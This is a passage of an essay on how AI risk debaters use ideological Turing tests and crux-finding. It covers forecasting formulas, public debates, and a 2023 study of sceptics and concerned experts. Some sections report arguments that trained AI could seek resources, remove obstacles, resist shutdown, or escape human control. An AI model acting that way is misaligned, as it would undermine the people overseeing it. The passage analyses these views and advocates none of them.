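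VOD = D(now) − [P*(C) × D(if C) + P*(not C) × D(if not C)]

D(now) compares the two people's P(U), D(if C) compares their P(U|C), and D(if not C) compares their P(U|not C). P*(C) is a compromise between their probabilities for C, calculated by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds, taking the square root, and converting the result back to a probability. If one person says 90% and the other 10%, the odds are 9 and 1/9, and the compromise is 50%.

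Rosenberg and colleagues call a question with a positive VOD a convergent crux and a question with a negative VOD a divergent crux. They divide VOD by the present disagreement to get the percentage of the maximum. A question that was certain to bring two people into full agreement, as the ideal double crux is, would score 100%.

In their own example, Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%. Alice is 99% sure that AI with human-level general abilities will arrive, and Bob is 99% sure that it won't. Bob would move to 60% if it arrived and to 0.4% if it didn't, while Alice would stay at 60% either way. Their disagreement is 1.28 now, and would be zero if such AI arrived and about 1.53 if it didn't. The compromise probability that it arrives is 50%, so the expected disagreement is about 0.77 and the VOD is 0.52, or 40% of the maximum. In percentage points, the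 gap would shrink from 59 to an expected 29.8, a reduction of almost half.

The compromise matters because people who disagree about C usually disagree about how much the answer will bring them together. For example, a sceptic in the 2023 study, whom the report calls Blake, gave a 0.2% chance of catastrophe and would hardly have moved on learning whether evaluators had found dangerous capabilities. A concerned participant, whom it calls Yael, gave 22.9% and would have gone to 30.5% if evaluators found the capabilities and 19.4% if they didn't. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that they would find them, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance.

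Yael and Blake were 22.7 points apart. With Yael's probability for C, the expected gap stays at 22.7, because Yael cannot expect to move towards Blake on balance and Blake barely moves. With Blake's probability, it falls to 20.9, because Blake thinks Yael is likely to get good news. With the compromise probability of 22.2%, it falls to 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, but they seem to have taken the logarithmic VOD, which is 5.35% of the maximum, and reduced the gap in points by that percentage. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives a reduction of 1 point instead of their 1.2.

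The proof for percentage points also holds for the institute's measure. If two people give C the same probability, the compromise is that same probability, and the expected value of D cannot be lower than its present value (a property called convexity). But the two measures differ in the earlier example of the concerned person at 25% and the sceptic at 1%. The expected gap in points stays at 24, while VOD is about −0.11, or −30% of the maximum. If the event doesn't happen, which is the most likely result, the concerned person's estimate would be 72 times as high as the sceptic's, up from 25 times today, which is a much deeper disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

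### Rare events that would matter greatly

Sabien's definition of a crux includes no minimum probability that the person will change their mind, and Tyre's questions don't cover that probability either. Someone can truthfully answer that an event would transform their view of AI risk even if they are almost sure it will never happen.

In the 2023 study, the median sceptic would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but thought this only about 0.2% likely. A sceptic with these forecasts expects the question to move their forecast by about 0.005 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" if they would raise a person's forecast and "green flags" if they would lower it, however likely the events are. They note that some people discussing AI risk use "crux" for events like these, while the institute reserves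 it for questions that matter even after accounting for how likely each answer is.

Both kinds of question are useful. A government might well want to agree in advance on what it would do after a red flag, because it would have little time to argue then. Two people choosing what to research this year would learn more from a question whose answer is in doubt. An event that a sceptic considers an unlikely red flag can still be an excellent double crux if concerned people think it is likely. This is the case in the ideal example, where each side would be surprised by the answer the other expects.

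### When the forecasts do not fit together

These calculations depend on conditional forecasts, which people find hard to make and can interpret in two ways. If C is that the American government passes strict AI regulation, someone who considers only the law's effect may lower their forecast, while someone who also considers what its passage would reveal may raise it, because governments might act only after something alarming had happened. The formula for P(U) requires the second kind of answer. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most of their participants gave it, and they warn against reading a higher conditional forecast as a claim that the event itself would be harmful.

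Two people may also imagine different events from the same question. If told that an AI had resisted being shut down, a concerned person might picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a technicality. Their conditional forecasts would then differ partly because they are about different events.

Even a single person's numbers can conflict. The institute asked its participants for P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), and calculated the remaining forecast:

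P(U|not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)) / P(not C)

Suppose a sceptic at 1% thinks C is 20% likely and says they would go to 10% if it happened. The formula then gives −1.25% for P(U|¬C), which is impossible. With P(U) at 1% and P(C) at 20%, P(U|C) can be at most 5%. People with very low forecasts run into this limit easily. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that their forecast will ever rise above 1%.

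One sceptic in the study noticed a similar problem unprompted. They had said on a call that events in the next seven years had perhaps a 50% chance of changing their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realised that the forecast might already be too low, and raised it tenfold.

An organiser can instead ask for all four probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod*, a free software package for these measures, has a separate function for that case. The four answers may then be inconsistent. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes someone who starts with P(U) at 10%, thinks through a related question, and finds that their answers imply 13%. The essay recommends treating the inconsistency as information, since a question that changes someone's mind while they consider it must be informative.

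That seems right about the value of thinking, but it can distort the score. Suppose someone first puts P(U) at 10%, then gives 13% for both P(U|C) and P(U|not C). C makes no difference to them, but the VOI formula gives a positive number because it compares both answers with the outdated 10%. It would be safer to show people the conflict, let them revise whichever number they trust least, and only then calculate. The organiser should also record the date of each forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, the same participant may have a different P(U) from one crux to the next, because people changed their minds during the eight weeks.

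### Why the values of several cruxes do not add up

Twenty questions that would each close 5% of a disagreement may not close all of it together, because their answers may be correlated. For example, a world in which evaluators find that AI systems seek power is probably also one in which AI can write and deploy new AI. Someone who had learned the first fact would be less surprised by the second and would move less, and if two questions always had the same answer, learning the second answer would not move them at all.

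Questions can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose someone fears a war if exactly one of two rival countries builds advanced AI, and thinks each has an independent 50% chance of building it. Learning whether one country had built it would leave their forecast of war unchanged, but if they learned about both, they would know whether exactly one had.

Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for forecasts on combinations of cruxes, so their scores cannot show how far a whole set of answers would bring the groups together. McCaslin and colleagues asked their forecasters about combinations of answers to four questions. Four yes-or-no questions have a manageable 16 combinations, but ten have 1,024, so an organiser with a long list would have to pick a few questions that seem unlikely to overlap.

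People can disagree about whether two questions overlap. In an example from the essay on conditional forecasting, Arjun thinks two questions about how governments handle crises are nearly the same, because he thinks both depend on how competent institutions are in general. Bernice thinks each crisis depends on different things, so she would learn something new from each answer. The essay suggests that people in this position should forecast each other's questions as well as their own, then check whether they disagree about the probabilities, how much each answer matters, or how the questions are connected.

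## How AI risk debaters have used the two exercises

People who argue about AI risk in public seldom attach probabilities to their cruxes, and most use looser versions of both exercises than Caplan and Sabien described. Readers can still usefully ask whether one side restated the other's view, who judged the restatement, whether the two sides found a shared crux, and whether anyone changed their mind.

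### Restating the other side

In July 2024 the podcast Doom Debates released a debate about AI doom between its host, Liron Shapira, and the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued about the subject with Yudkowsky in 2008. Shapira put the chance of doom at about 50%, and Hanson put it below 1%. To prepare, Shapira read nearly everything Hanson had written about AI doom and rehearsed Hanson's side. He called the rehearsal an ideological Turing test.

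The rehearsal had no blind judges who shared Hanson's view, and Shapira admitted after the debate that it had not prepared him for all of the real Hanson's answers. He was surprised by Hanson's explanation of why humans have been so successful. Shapira credits the general intelligence of individual brains, while Hanson credits people's ability to copy one another and so accumulate innovations, and thinks that apes who copied better could have had growing economies too. Someone who agreed with Hanson could have told Shapira beforehand whether the imitation of Hanson gave copying enough weight.

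A listener who already thinks AI is very dangerous can't judge whether someone is imitating a sceptic accurately, just as atheists couldn't judge the Christian answers in Libresco's ideological Turing test. If the imitation is wrong, the imitator may practise replies to arguments that sceptics don't make.

The debate was a better test than the rehearsal, because Hanson could answer for himself. But Shapira's later analysis contains more guesses about what Hanson would say, for instance that developers will keep improving today's training methods until those methods are good enough. Hanson could have marked each guess right or wrong in a few minutes.

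In the notes for another episode, Doom Debates credits Shapira with passing an ideological Turing test while talking to Steven Balik, a critic of Yudkowsky. It is unclear who decided that Shapira had passed. Balik could object to a bad summary during the conversation, so this was closer to Rogers's exercise than to Caplan's. They were also arguing about whether Yudkowsky had called for violence in a magazine article, not about how dangerous AI is.

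Holden Karnofsky disliked it when people steelmanned his arguments, and he took more care with an argument from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In late 2022 Soares told him that his writing about AI risk left out a key difficulty in alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. They discussed it on Slack, and Karnofsky (2023) then published a summary, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. Writing the summary probably took them longer than the discussion did.

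Karnofsky and Soares imagined developers training a much larger version of the language model GPT-3 to act exactly like a particular alignment researcher. Karnofsky chose this method because it seemed unusually safe, since a faithful copy of a decent person would not do anything terrible. Soares thought it would very probably produce a dangerous AI anyway. To do original research, the model would have to learn habits such as gaining knowledge and resources, removing obstacles and rethinking its own aims. These habits help with almost any goal, and people display them constantly in the text the model learns from. Soares was about 85% confident that the model would learn them well before it learned to avoid plainly dangerous actions in unfamiliar situations. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely.

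Karnofsky labelled which parts of the summary were whose opinion, and Soares reviewed all of it. Soares wrote "I broadly endorse this" about the account of his own view, adding that he would have used some of the words differently. The summary satisfies Rogers's rule but not Caplan's, because Soares knew who had written it and had helped to correct it. It was probably still good enough for finding out why the two disagreed, since Karnofsky could state Soares's argument in detail, to Soares's satisfaction, and still not believe it.

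The person who featured *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* praised Karnofsky's attempt to pass Soares's ideological Turing test and thought the post might be the best public write-up of a double crux. This confused another reader, because the post never mentions double crux. Karnofsky and Soares had looked for cruxes without following any set procedure.

### Cruxes that are hard to check

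Karnofsky suggested two possible cruxes. The first was whether a realistic amount of training could make an AI reliably avoid plainly dangerous actions. The second was whether useful alignment research requires an AI to thoroughly rethink its goals. Karnofsky thought the second might matter more, because if Soares was right about it, Karnofsky would find reliable avoidance much less plausible.

Karnofsky also described what evidence should move each of them towards the other's view. Soares should move towards Karnofsky if AI systems trained much like those of 2023 became the main contributors to good alignment papers, but were still silly in many ways and no disaster followed. Karnofsky would move towards Soares if AI was often the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, but produced no alignment research of that kind.

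Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear answer, because he considers much existing alignment research obviously hopeless. Karnofsky also saw that if AI wrote papers that impressed him but not Soares, each would think he had been proved right. They could have chosen a third person to judge the papers, or graded some existing papers together to see how far apart their standards were. They also set no date by which a lack of good papers would count against Karnofsky.

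Soares attributed his confidence to a game he had played in his head. One player proposes a way the trained AI could go wrong, and the other describes an example in the training data that would have corrected it. The first player then proposes a subtler failure, and so on. Soares and Karnofsky each expected to win if they played against each other, and several readers asked them to try. Even a few rounds might have shown where they began to disagree about training.

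Karnofsky found Soares's argument more reasonable than others he had heard for a similar conclusion, but he wasn't sure that his own estimate of the probability of doom had changed at all. Soares said he was very confident of doom because there were many separate routes to it, and this was only one of them. So even if Karnofsky had persuaded him completely, Soares would have had other reasons to expect a catastrophe. They had found possible cruxes for the question they were discussing, but at least for Soares, that question was not a crux for AI risk as a whole.

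When a debater divides a case into separate claims, some of them may not be cruxes. In *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, Shapira (2026) defended three claims at a conference in Berkeley: that AI vastly more capable than people is coming soon, that developers won't align the first such systems, and that the outcome would be lethal even if they did. Challengers took on one claim at a time. But showing that developers will succeed at alignment would leave the third claim untouched, and with it much of the case for doom. The claim about timing is a better candidate for a crux, because Shapira told a reader in 2024 that the most likely reason to become less worried would be learning that AI was much further from human intelligence than it seemed, perhaps by 50 years or more.

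Hanson's argument has the opposite structure, because it treats catastrophe as requiring several things to go wrong together. Shapira counted seven assumptions and illustrated the reasoning by making each of them 50% likely and independent of the others:

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%

If Hanson reasoned this way and then learned that one of the assumptions was certainly true, his forecast would only double, to 1.6%. Shapira objected that the assumptions are not independent. If an AI improves extremely fast and has goals that conflict with ours, it becomes much more likely that people will fail to monitor it and shut it down. Suppose the first assumption is 50% likely, and each of the other six is 90% likely given the ones before it. The result is then

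0.5 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 27%

Two people could give similar answers about each assumption on its own and still reach very different forecasts. To find out why, they would need to ask each other how much the failure of one assumption makes the next more likely to fail, which a list of cruxes leaves out.

After the debate, Shapira named two main cruxes. One was whether a single mind can become vastly better than humanity at achieving its goals, or whether only a whole culture can have that kind of power. The other was whether economic data, such as the rate at which AI replaces workers, would give people enough warning. These seem to be real points of disagreement, but they are Shapira's own account, and he does not report Hanson saying how much either would change his mind. The disagreement about warning is also hard to settle by waiting, because Hanson wants to see AI take over many more jobs before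 he worries, and Shapira thinks that by then it will be too late to act.

### Looking for something to bet on

In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosted a long series of written conversations on Discord and published the transcripts almost unedited. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky began the series, with Nate Soares as moderator. Ngo and Soares wrote running summaries that the other participants could answer, which let Yudkowsky correct misunderstandings. But nobody had to pass as a holder of the opposing view, as an ideological Turing test requires.

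Yudkowsky also argued with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI progress to be more continuous than Yudkowsky did. Each thought the other was misreading the history of AI. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky's discussion, Christiano said Yudkowsky seemed to overestimate the size of the jump made by AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Christiano also asked whether Yudkowsky had a prediction for how chess programs had improved over time, and whether the arrival of neural networks would show up as a noticeable jump.

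In his exchange with Christiano that November, Yudkowsky said that reports about a game-playing system called EfficientZero, if true, looked like a straightforward refutation of Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. Two weeks earlier, he had noted a very small piece of evidence in Christiano's favour. Results that are already known make poor tests, because each side can find a way to fit them to its own view.

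A reader of a later exchange noticed that the two sides also wanted different things from each other. Christiano asked for concrete problems and thought Yudkowsky and Soares were being vague about them, while they asked for concrete solutions.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, and a company spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but struggled to write terms under which Yudkowsky could collect before the world ended. They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction too, but found no clear-cut event that would resolve in time.

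Yudkowsky and Christiano could agree to bet on only one forecast, whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at 8%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) stated in advance how a gold medal would change his other forecasts. His chance of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his chance of a "hard takeoff", in which AI surpasses human ability very quickly, from 30% to perhaps 50%.

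Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility rather than money. Yudkowsky had given an AI a 16% chance of winning a gold medal and Christiano had given it 8%, so a win would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8) = 1 bit of credit. If no AI won, Christiano would earn only log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits, because both expected that outcome. Christiano first suggested that a win should double the weight people gave to Yudkowsky's opinion compared with his own. A commenter thought this was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano largely agreed.

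Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its models had performed at gold-medal level, and its team later discussed the result in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that people had mixed up two deadlines, the end of 2025 and the start of that year's contest, and that he meant an AI built before the contest. The market eventually resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

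This is the clearest outcome of any of the public exchanges, but it resolved very little of the original disagreement. Christiano's figures imply that his chance of a hard takeoff would have fallen only slightly if no AI had won gold:

(0.30 − 0.08 × 0.50) / 0.92 ≈ 28%

If Yudkowsky had accepted the same two conditional forecasts, 50% after a gold medal and 28% otherwise, the eight-point difference between their Olympiad forecasts would have accounted for less than two percentage points (0.08 × 22) of any disagreement about a hard takeoff. Christiano described the question as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He said there were many better questions, but the two had failed to find one on which they disagreed. When the result came in, one reader admitted losing track of what the two had originally disagreed about.

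Writing down the updates was still useful, because it let other people hold Christiano to them. A commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* brought up the 40% figure while discussing what an Olympiad win should mean. Christiano's views have since moved much further. By November 2026, he saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Nearly five years of other evidence had arrived by then, so the Olympiad probably explains little of the change.

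### Agreement about the next few years

Another search for near-term disagreements followed two widely read forecasts published in April 2025. "AI 2027", co-written by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicted that AI would automate AI research and then transform the world very quickly. "AI as Normal Technology", by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicted that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none.

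*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points on which the two sides agree. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Nobody had to state the opposing position alone, so the exercise did not test whether anyone could.

The two camps agree on some substantial points. Both define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. "AI 2027" accepts that AI will be a fairly normal technology until something close to strong AGI exists. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that if it arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all and their own framework would have failed. So the two camps largely agree about what would follow if strong AGI arrived soon, but disagree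 about whether it will. This is close to the ideal double crux described in the previous section.

The two sides know roughly why they disagree. "AI 2027" predicts that AI that improves AI will set off very rapid progress. Kapoor and Narayanan expect progress to run into limits outside the laboratory, because systems have to learn from real-world use. They say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself.

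Other points are easier to agree to. Kapoor and colleagues all think it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI will outscore the best human experts on every benchmark that the leading developers then used. They also agree that they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029. Someone who gives either event a 20% chance could accept these statements, and so could someone who gives it 80%. Listing each camp's probabilities for the two events would have shown whether they agreed.

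One reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The authors had no answer ready, but said they were working together on measurements that could tell the two futures apart. They also agreed on much policy. They all think that alignment is unsolved, that current AI should not control critical systems, that independent auditors should evaluate the leading developers' systems, and that governments should watch for rapid improvements made in secret.

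### The same dispute in 2023 and 2026

Kokotajlo has also argued twice, three years apart, with the researcher Ege Erdil. Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined them for the first discussion, on LessWrong in November 2023, and Oliver Habryka moderated. *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2023) records the three hours they spent writing to one another about when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. People who expect powerful AI soon also expect less time to make it safe, though these medians aren't forecasts of catastrophe.

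The crux they discussed most was transfer, the ability to quickly learn something very unlike anything in training. Cotra pointed out that human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah yet can run companies, and that language models had nothing comparable. Erdil was asked to imagine an AI that had practised only on platform games, adventure games and visual novels, and then became decent at its first shooting game within about an hour. He said this would probably move him substantially towards the shorter forecasts. It would also have moved Cotra towards Kokotajlo's position. Kokotajlo did not consider extreme transfer a crux for himself.

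Cotra and Erdil both doubted that AI would get much better at transfer in the next few years, so they couldn't expect finding out whether it did to narrow the gap between them much. If AI did get much better at it, Erdil would move towards Cotra's old position, but Cotra would move away from that position too. They disagreed about how much AI could achieve without transfer. Cotra thought developers could still speed up progress by training AI directly to do AI research. Erdil expected odd weaknesses to persist and prevent AI from fully automating that research.

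Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives in late 2026. All three then said what probability they would give to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 after seeing each stage happen.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil | Gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% | 44 points |
| Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% | 44 points |
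| Autumn 2024: it becomes a popular assistant that works unattended | 65% | 37% | 12% | 53 points |
| Early 2025: a larger model plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% | 55 points |
| Autumn 2025: millions use AI as a coworker, and AI researchers are twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% | 60 points |
| Early 2026: AI does basically all of its developer's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% | 0 points |
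| Autumn 2026: superintelligent AI arrives | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

At every stage, Kokotajlo and Erdil either shift their views in the same direction or keep them unchanged, yet the gap between them grows until AI has taken over almost all AI research. They would agree only then, when it would be rather late to make use of the agreement.

Even that agreement came partly from ambiguous wording. Cotra was surprised that Erdil would jump from 30% to 95%. Erdil explained that he had imagined an AI running the whole laboratory. If it did only the research, he said, he might raise his forecast slightly or not at all. All three had said the stages were vague, and asking for numbers exposed a misunderstanding they might otherwise have missed.

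Later events changed people's forecasts more than the conversation did. In a review written about a year afterwards, Cotra said her timeline had shortened substantially, mainly because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take people a few hours. That was not the kind of transfer discussed in the conversation. Another reviewer observed that progress was outrunning Erdil's median scenario. Erdil had imagined a single AI company earning $30 billion a year after ten years, but the revenue trend pointed to about three years. He had thought AI might win an Olympiad gold medal in five years, and it took less than two.

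Kokotajlo and Erdil met again on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. Patel, a well-informed interviewer, began *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) by misstating Kokotajlo's view, saying that Kokotajlo thought AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him in one sentence. He thought people would probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slowed down substantially, but he did not think everyone would probably be dead by then.

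The gap between the two guests had narrowed. Erdil now gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. In 2023 his median for remote jobs had been in the 2060s, so he had clearly moved a long way, though the two questions differ somewhat. Kokotajlo now thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He had also moved away from the common ground of a year earlier, when he agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

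Erdil also predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store. This sounds a lot like the demonstration he said in 2023 would change his mind, but whether it matches depends on how the AI learns. An AI that picks up an unfamiliar kind of game within an hour shows transfer, while one that has practised on thousands of similar games may not. If Erdil had written down the exact conditions in 2023, it would be easier to tell whether he has already made the update he promised.

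Erdil named the "software-only singularity" as his main disagreement with Kokotajlo. In this scenario, AI keeps making better AI with a fixed supply of computer chips, so fast that perhaps ten years of progress would take six months. Erdil thought this 10% to 20% likely in the next three years. This dispute is more specific than whether AI is dangerous, but it is nearly the same as the forecast they were trying to explain. A more useful crux would be something they could observe earlier, such as how much faster a company's algorithms improve as AI does more of the research with the same supply of chips.

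Patel identified another crux, which was how AI systems would treat people if the systems were far more numerous and capable, and whether current AI's mostly pleasant behaviour is good evidence about that. Kokotajlo and Erdil could agree on exactly when superintelligence will arrive and still disagree about this. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Both thought even Erdil's 20% was high enough that the world needs a serious plan.

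### How typical these cases are

None of these people ran a formal ideological Turing test. Shapira called a rehearsal by that name, and Karnofsky had his summary checked only by the person whose view it described. Any claim that a critic of AI risk, or a believer in it, could not pass the test is therefore a guess.

Searches for cruxes are much more common than ideological Turing tests, and they usually turn up something. But the questions people could check were not the ones that divided them most. An AI's performance at the Olympiad was easy to check but had little to do with the speed of takeoff, and Cotra and Erdil had similar expectations about transfer. The common-ground statement records a disagreement about whether strong AGI is coming soon, but the answer may be years away.

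Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AI will improve suddenly, as did Shapira and Hanson, and Kokotajlo and Erdil. Karnofsky named this as a major disagreement he had with Soares and Yudkowsky. It also came up in a series of discussions that the AI company Conjecture held with other organisations in 2022. In *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, Connor Leahy is the more pessimistic and expects AI capabilities to jump rapidly. *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, from the same series, covers Gabriel Alfour's pessimism, which rested partly on a reckless race between developers. So people worried about AI do not all have the same crux, but the speed of progress would be a sensible place to start looking for one.

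Few people report changing their forecasts because of a conversation. On another podcast, Shapira discussed why guests on Doom Debates never change their minds, but mentioned one exception. Participants have found Kokotajlo's exercise with stages valuable, and he has repeated it several times since 2023, but a reviewer of Cotra and colleagues' dialogue wasn't sure how many had changed their minds. Christiano, Cotra and Erdil have all changed their forecasts a lot over the years, apparently mostly because AI improved faster than they had expected.

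Public cases may mislead us about how well the exercises work. Two colleagues who settle a disagreement over lunch have no reason to publish a transcript, and most of the successes Tyre remembered were between people who worked together. People with public reputations also have more to lose by changing their minds in front of an audience. On the other hand, some conversations probably went so badly that nobody wanted to publish them. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so we can't estimate a success rate from the public cases.

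These conversations also involve a small circle of people. Kokotajlo took part in three of them, and Yudkowsky, Christiano, Soares and Cotra appear repeatedly. Nearly all of these people take the danger seriously. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, who was often the more optimistic one in 2021, now sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Hanson is the only participant here with a stated estimate of doom below 1%. The conversations are therefore better evidence of why concerned people disagree with one another than of why sceptics disagree with them. To study the disagreement with sceptics, an organiser would have to recruit people from both groups, ask them all the same questions, and record their forecasts before and after they talked.

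## The 2023 study that brought AI risk sceptics and concerned experts together

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited AI risk sceptics and concerned experts, asked them the same questions, and recorded their forecasts before and after eight weeks of discussion. The two groups learned to describe each other's arguments fairly well, but their forecasts barely changed. Rosenberg and colleagues published the full report in March 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the study in December 2025.

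### The tournament that came before it

The institute had already tried to get such people to persuade one another. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. They had four months to talk and incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

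Some readers blamed the tournament. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, split with a dozen other questions, was too little to absorb them. Damien Laird wrote that people commented less and less as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent AI advances were hype, so he was unprepared to argue with them.

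If these critics were right, a smaller group with better experts and more time should have come closer to agreement. The 2023 study was partly a test of this prediction.

### How the study worked

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The researchers chose sceptics who had explained their forecasts well and seemed easy to work with. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the researchers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended the first of these concerned participants.

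The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series on why this may be the most important century, along with other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The concerned group had no comparable introduction to sceptical arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, so the sceptics had a much better chance to learn the other side's case.

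Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views, much as Carl Rogers had recommended, and then looked for cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. Most of the remaining discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when people became combative.

Researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and participants spent up to ten minutes on each. Participants also spent about an hour on each of four questions, some of them new versions of earlier ones, and wrote explanations.

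### Whether the two sides understood each other

In a survey at the end, the researchers asked everyone for the best three arguments put forward by each side. They then grouped the answers. These were the arguments for a lower risk:

| Sceptics' own arguments | Concerned participants' version |
|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Extinction would take several failures, many of them unprecedented |
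| Killing everyone is hard, and many people could survive | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people is not |
| Theory should not count for much without real examples | The arguments are mostly theoretical, with little evidence behind them |
| People will probably solve alignment and control | People may be able to stop dangerous AI, as they have controlled other dangerous technologies |
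| There is too little evidence that AI will want to harm large numbers of people | No match |
| 2100 is too soon, even if dangerous AI arrives eventually | No match |

And these were the arguments for a higher risk:

| Concerned participants' own arguments | Sceptics' version |
|---|---|
| Survival would require many things to go right | No match |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to transformative technology | Past frequencies are hard to use in unprecedented situations |
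| Progress is fast and on a steep path | Progress has been very fast, often faster than people predicted |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
| Alignment is hard, and nobody knows how to solve it | Alignment is technically difficult |
| Short-term incentives may make AI companies incautious | Incentives may make developers less cautious |
| No match | Powerful technology that people understand poorly is inherently risky |
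| No match | Extreme dangers call for caution even if they are unlikely |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that each side had a good idea of what the other thought, and most of the entries do match. But the sceptics' two unmatched arguments, about timing and AI's goals, concern issues that the researchers later named as main sources of the disagreement. The concerned group's unmatched argument, that survival needs many things to go right, also turned out to be central.

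Some of these gaps may come from how the researchers grouped participants' comments. One concerned participant wrote that killing everyone "probably requires that the AI actively wants to kill everyone", which is close to the sceptics' point about motives. But the researchers put this comment under the difficulty of killing everyone.

The last row of the second table shows a different kind of mismatch. Sceptics were much more likely than concerned participants to name caution about unlikely dangers as one of the best arguments for concern. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% has little need for an argument about small chances, so a sceptic who relied on it while imitating a concerned person might well have revealed that they were a sceptic.

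The survey was weaker than an ideological Turing test in several ways. The researchers decided what matched, knowing which side had written each answer, and no blind judges from either group checked their decisions. Nobody asked follow-up questions, so participants could repeat short statements such as "alignment is hard", which are easy to pick up in eight weeks of discussion, without knowing how a believer would defend them. The question also asked for the best arguments, so participants could leave out one that the other side relied on but they themselves found weak. One sceptic did write in character as a concerned person: "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding, the risk-skeptic team has provided no convincing argument".

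Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned experts, six were satisfied or very satisfied and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. The researchers did not ask participants whether they felt understood, but some commented that the other group misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

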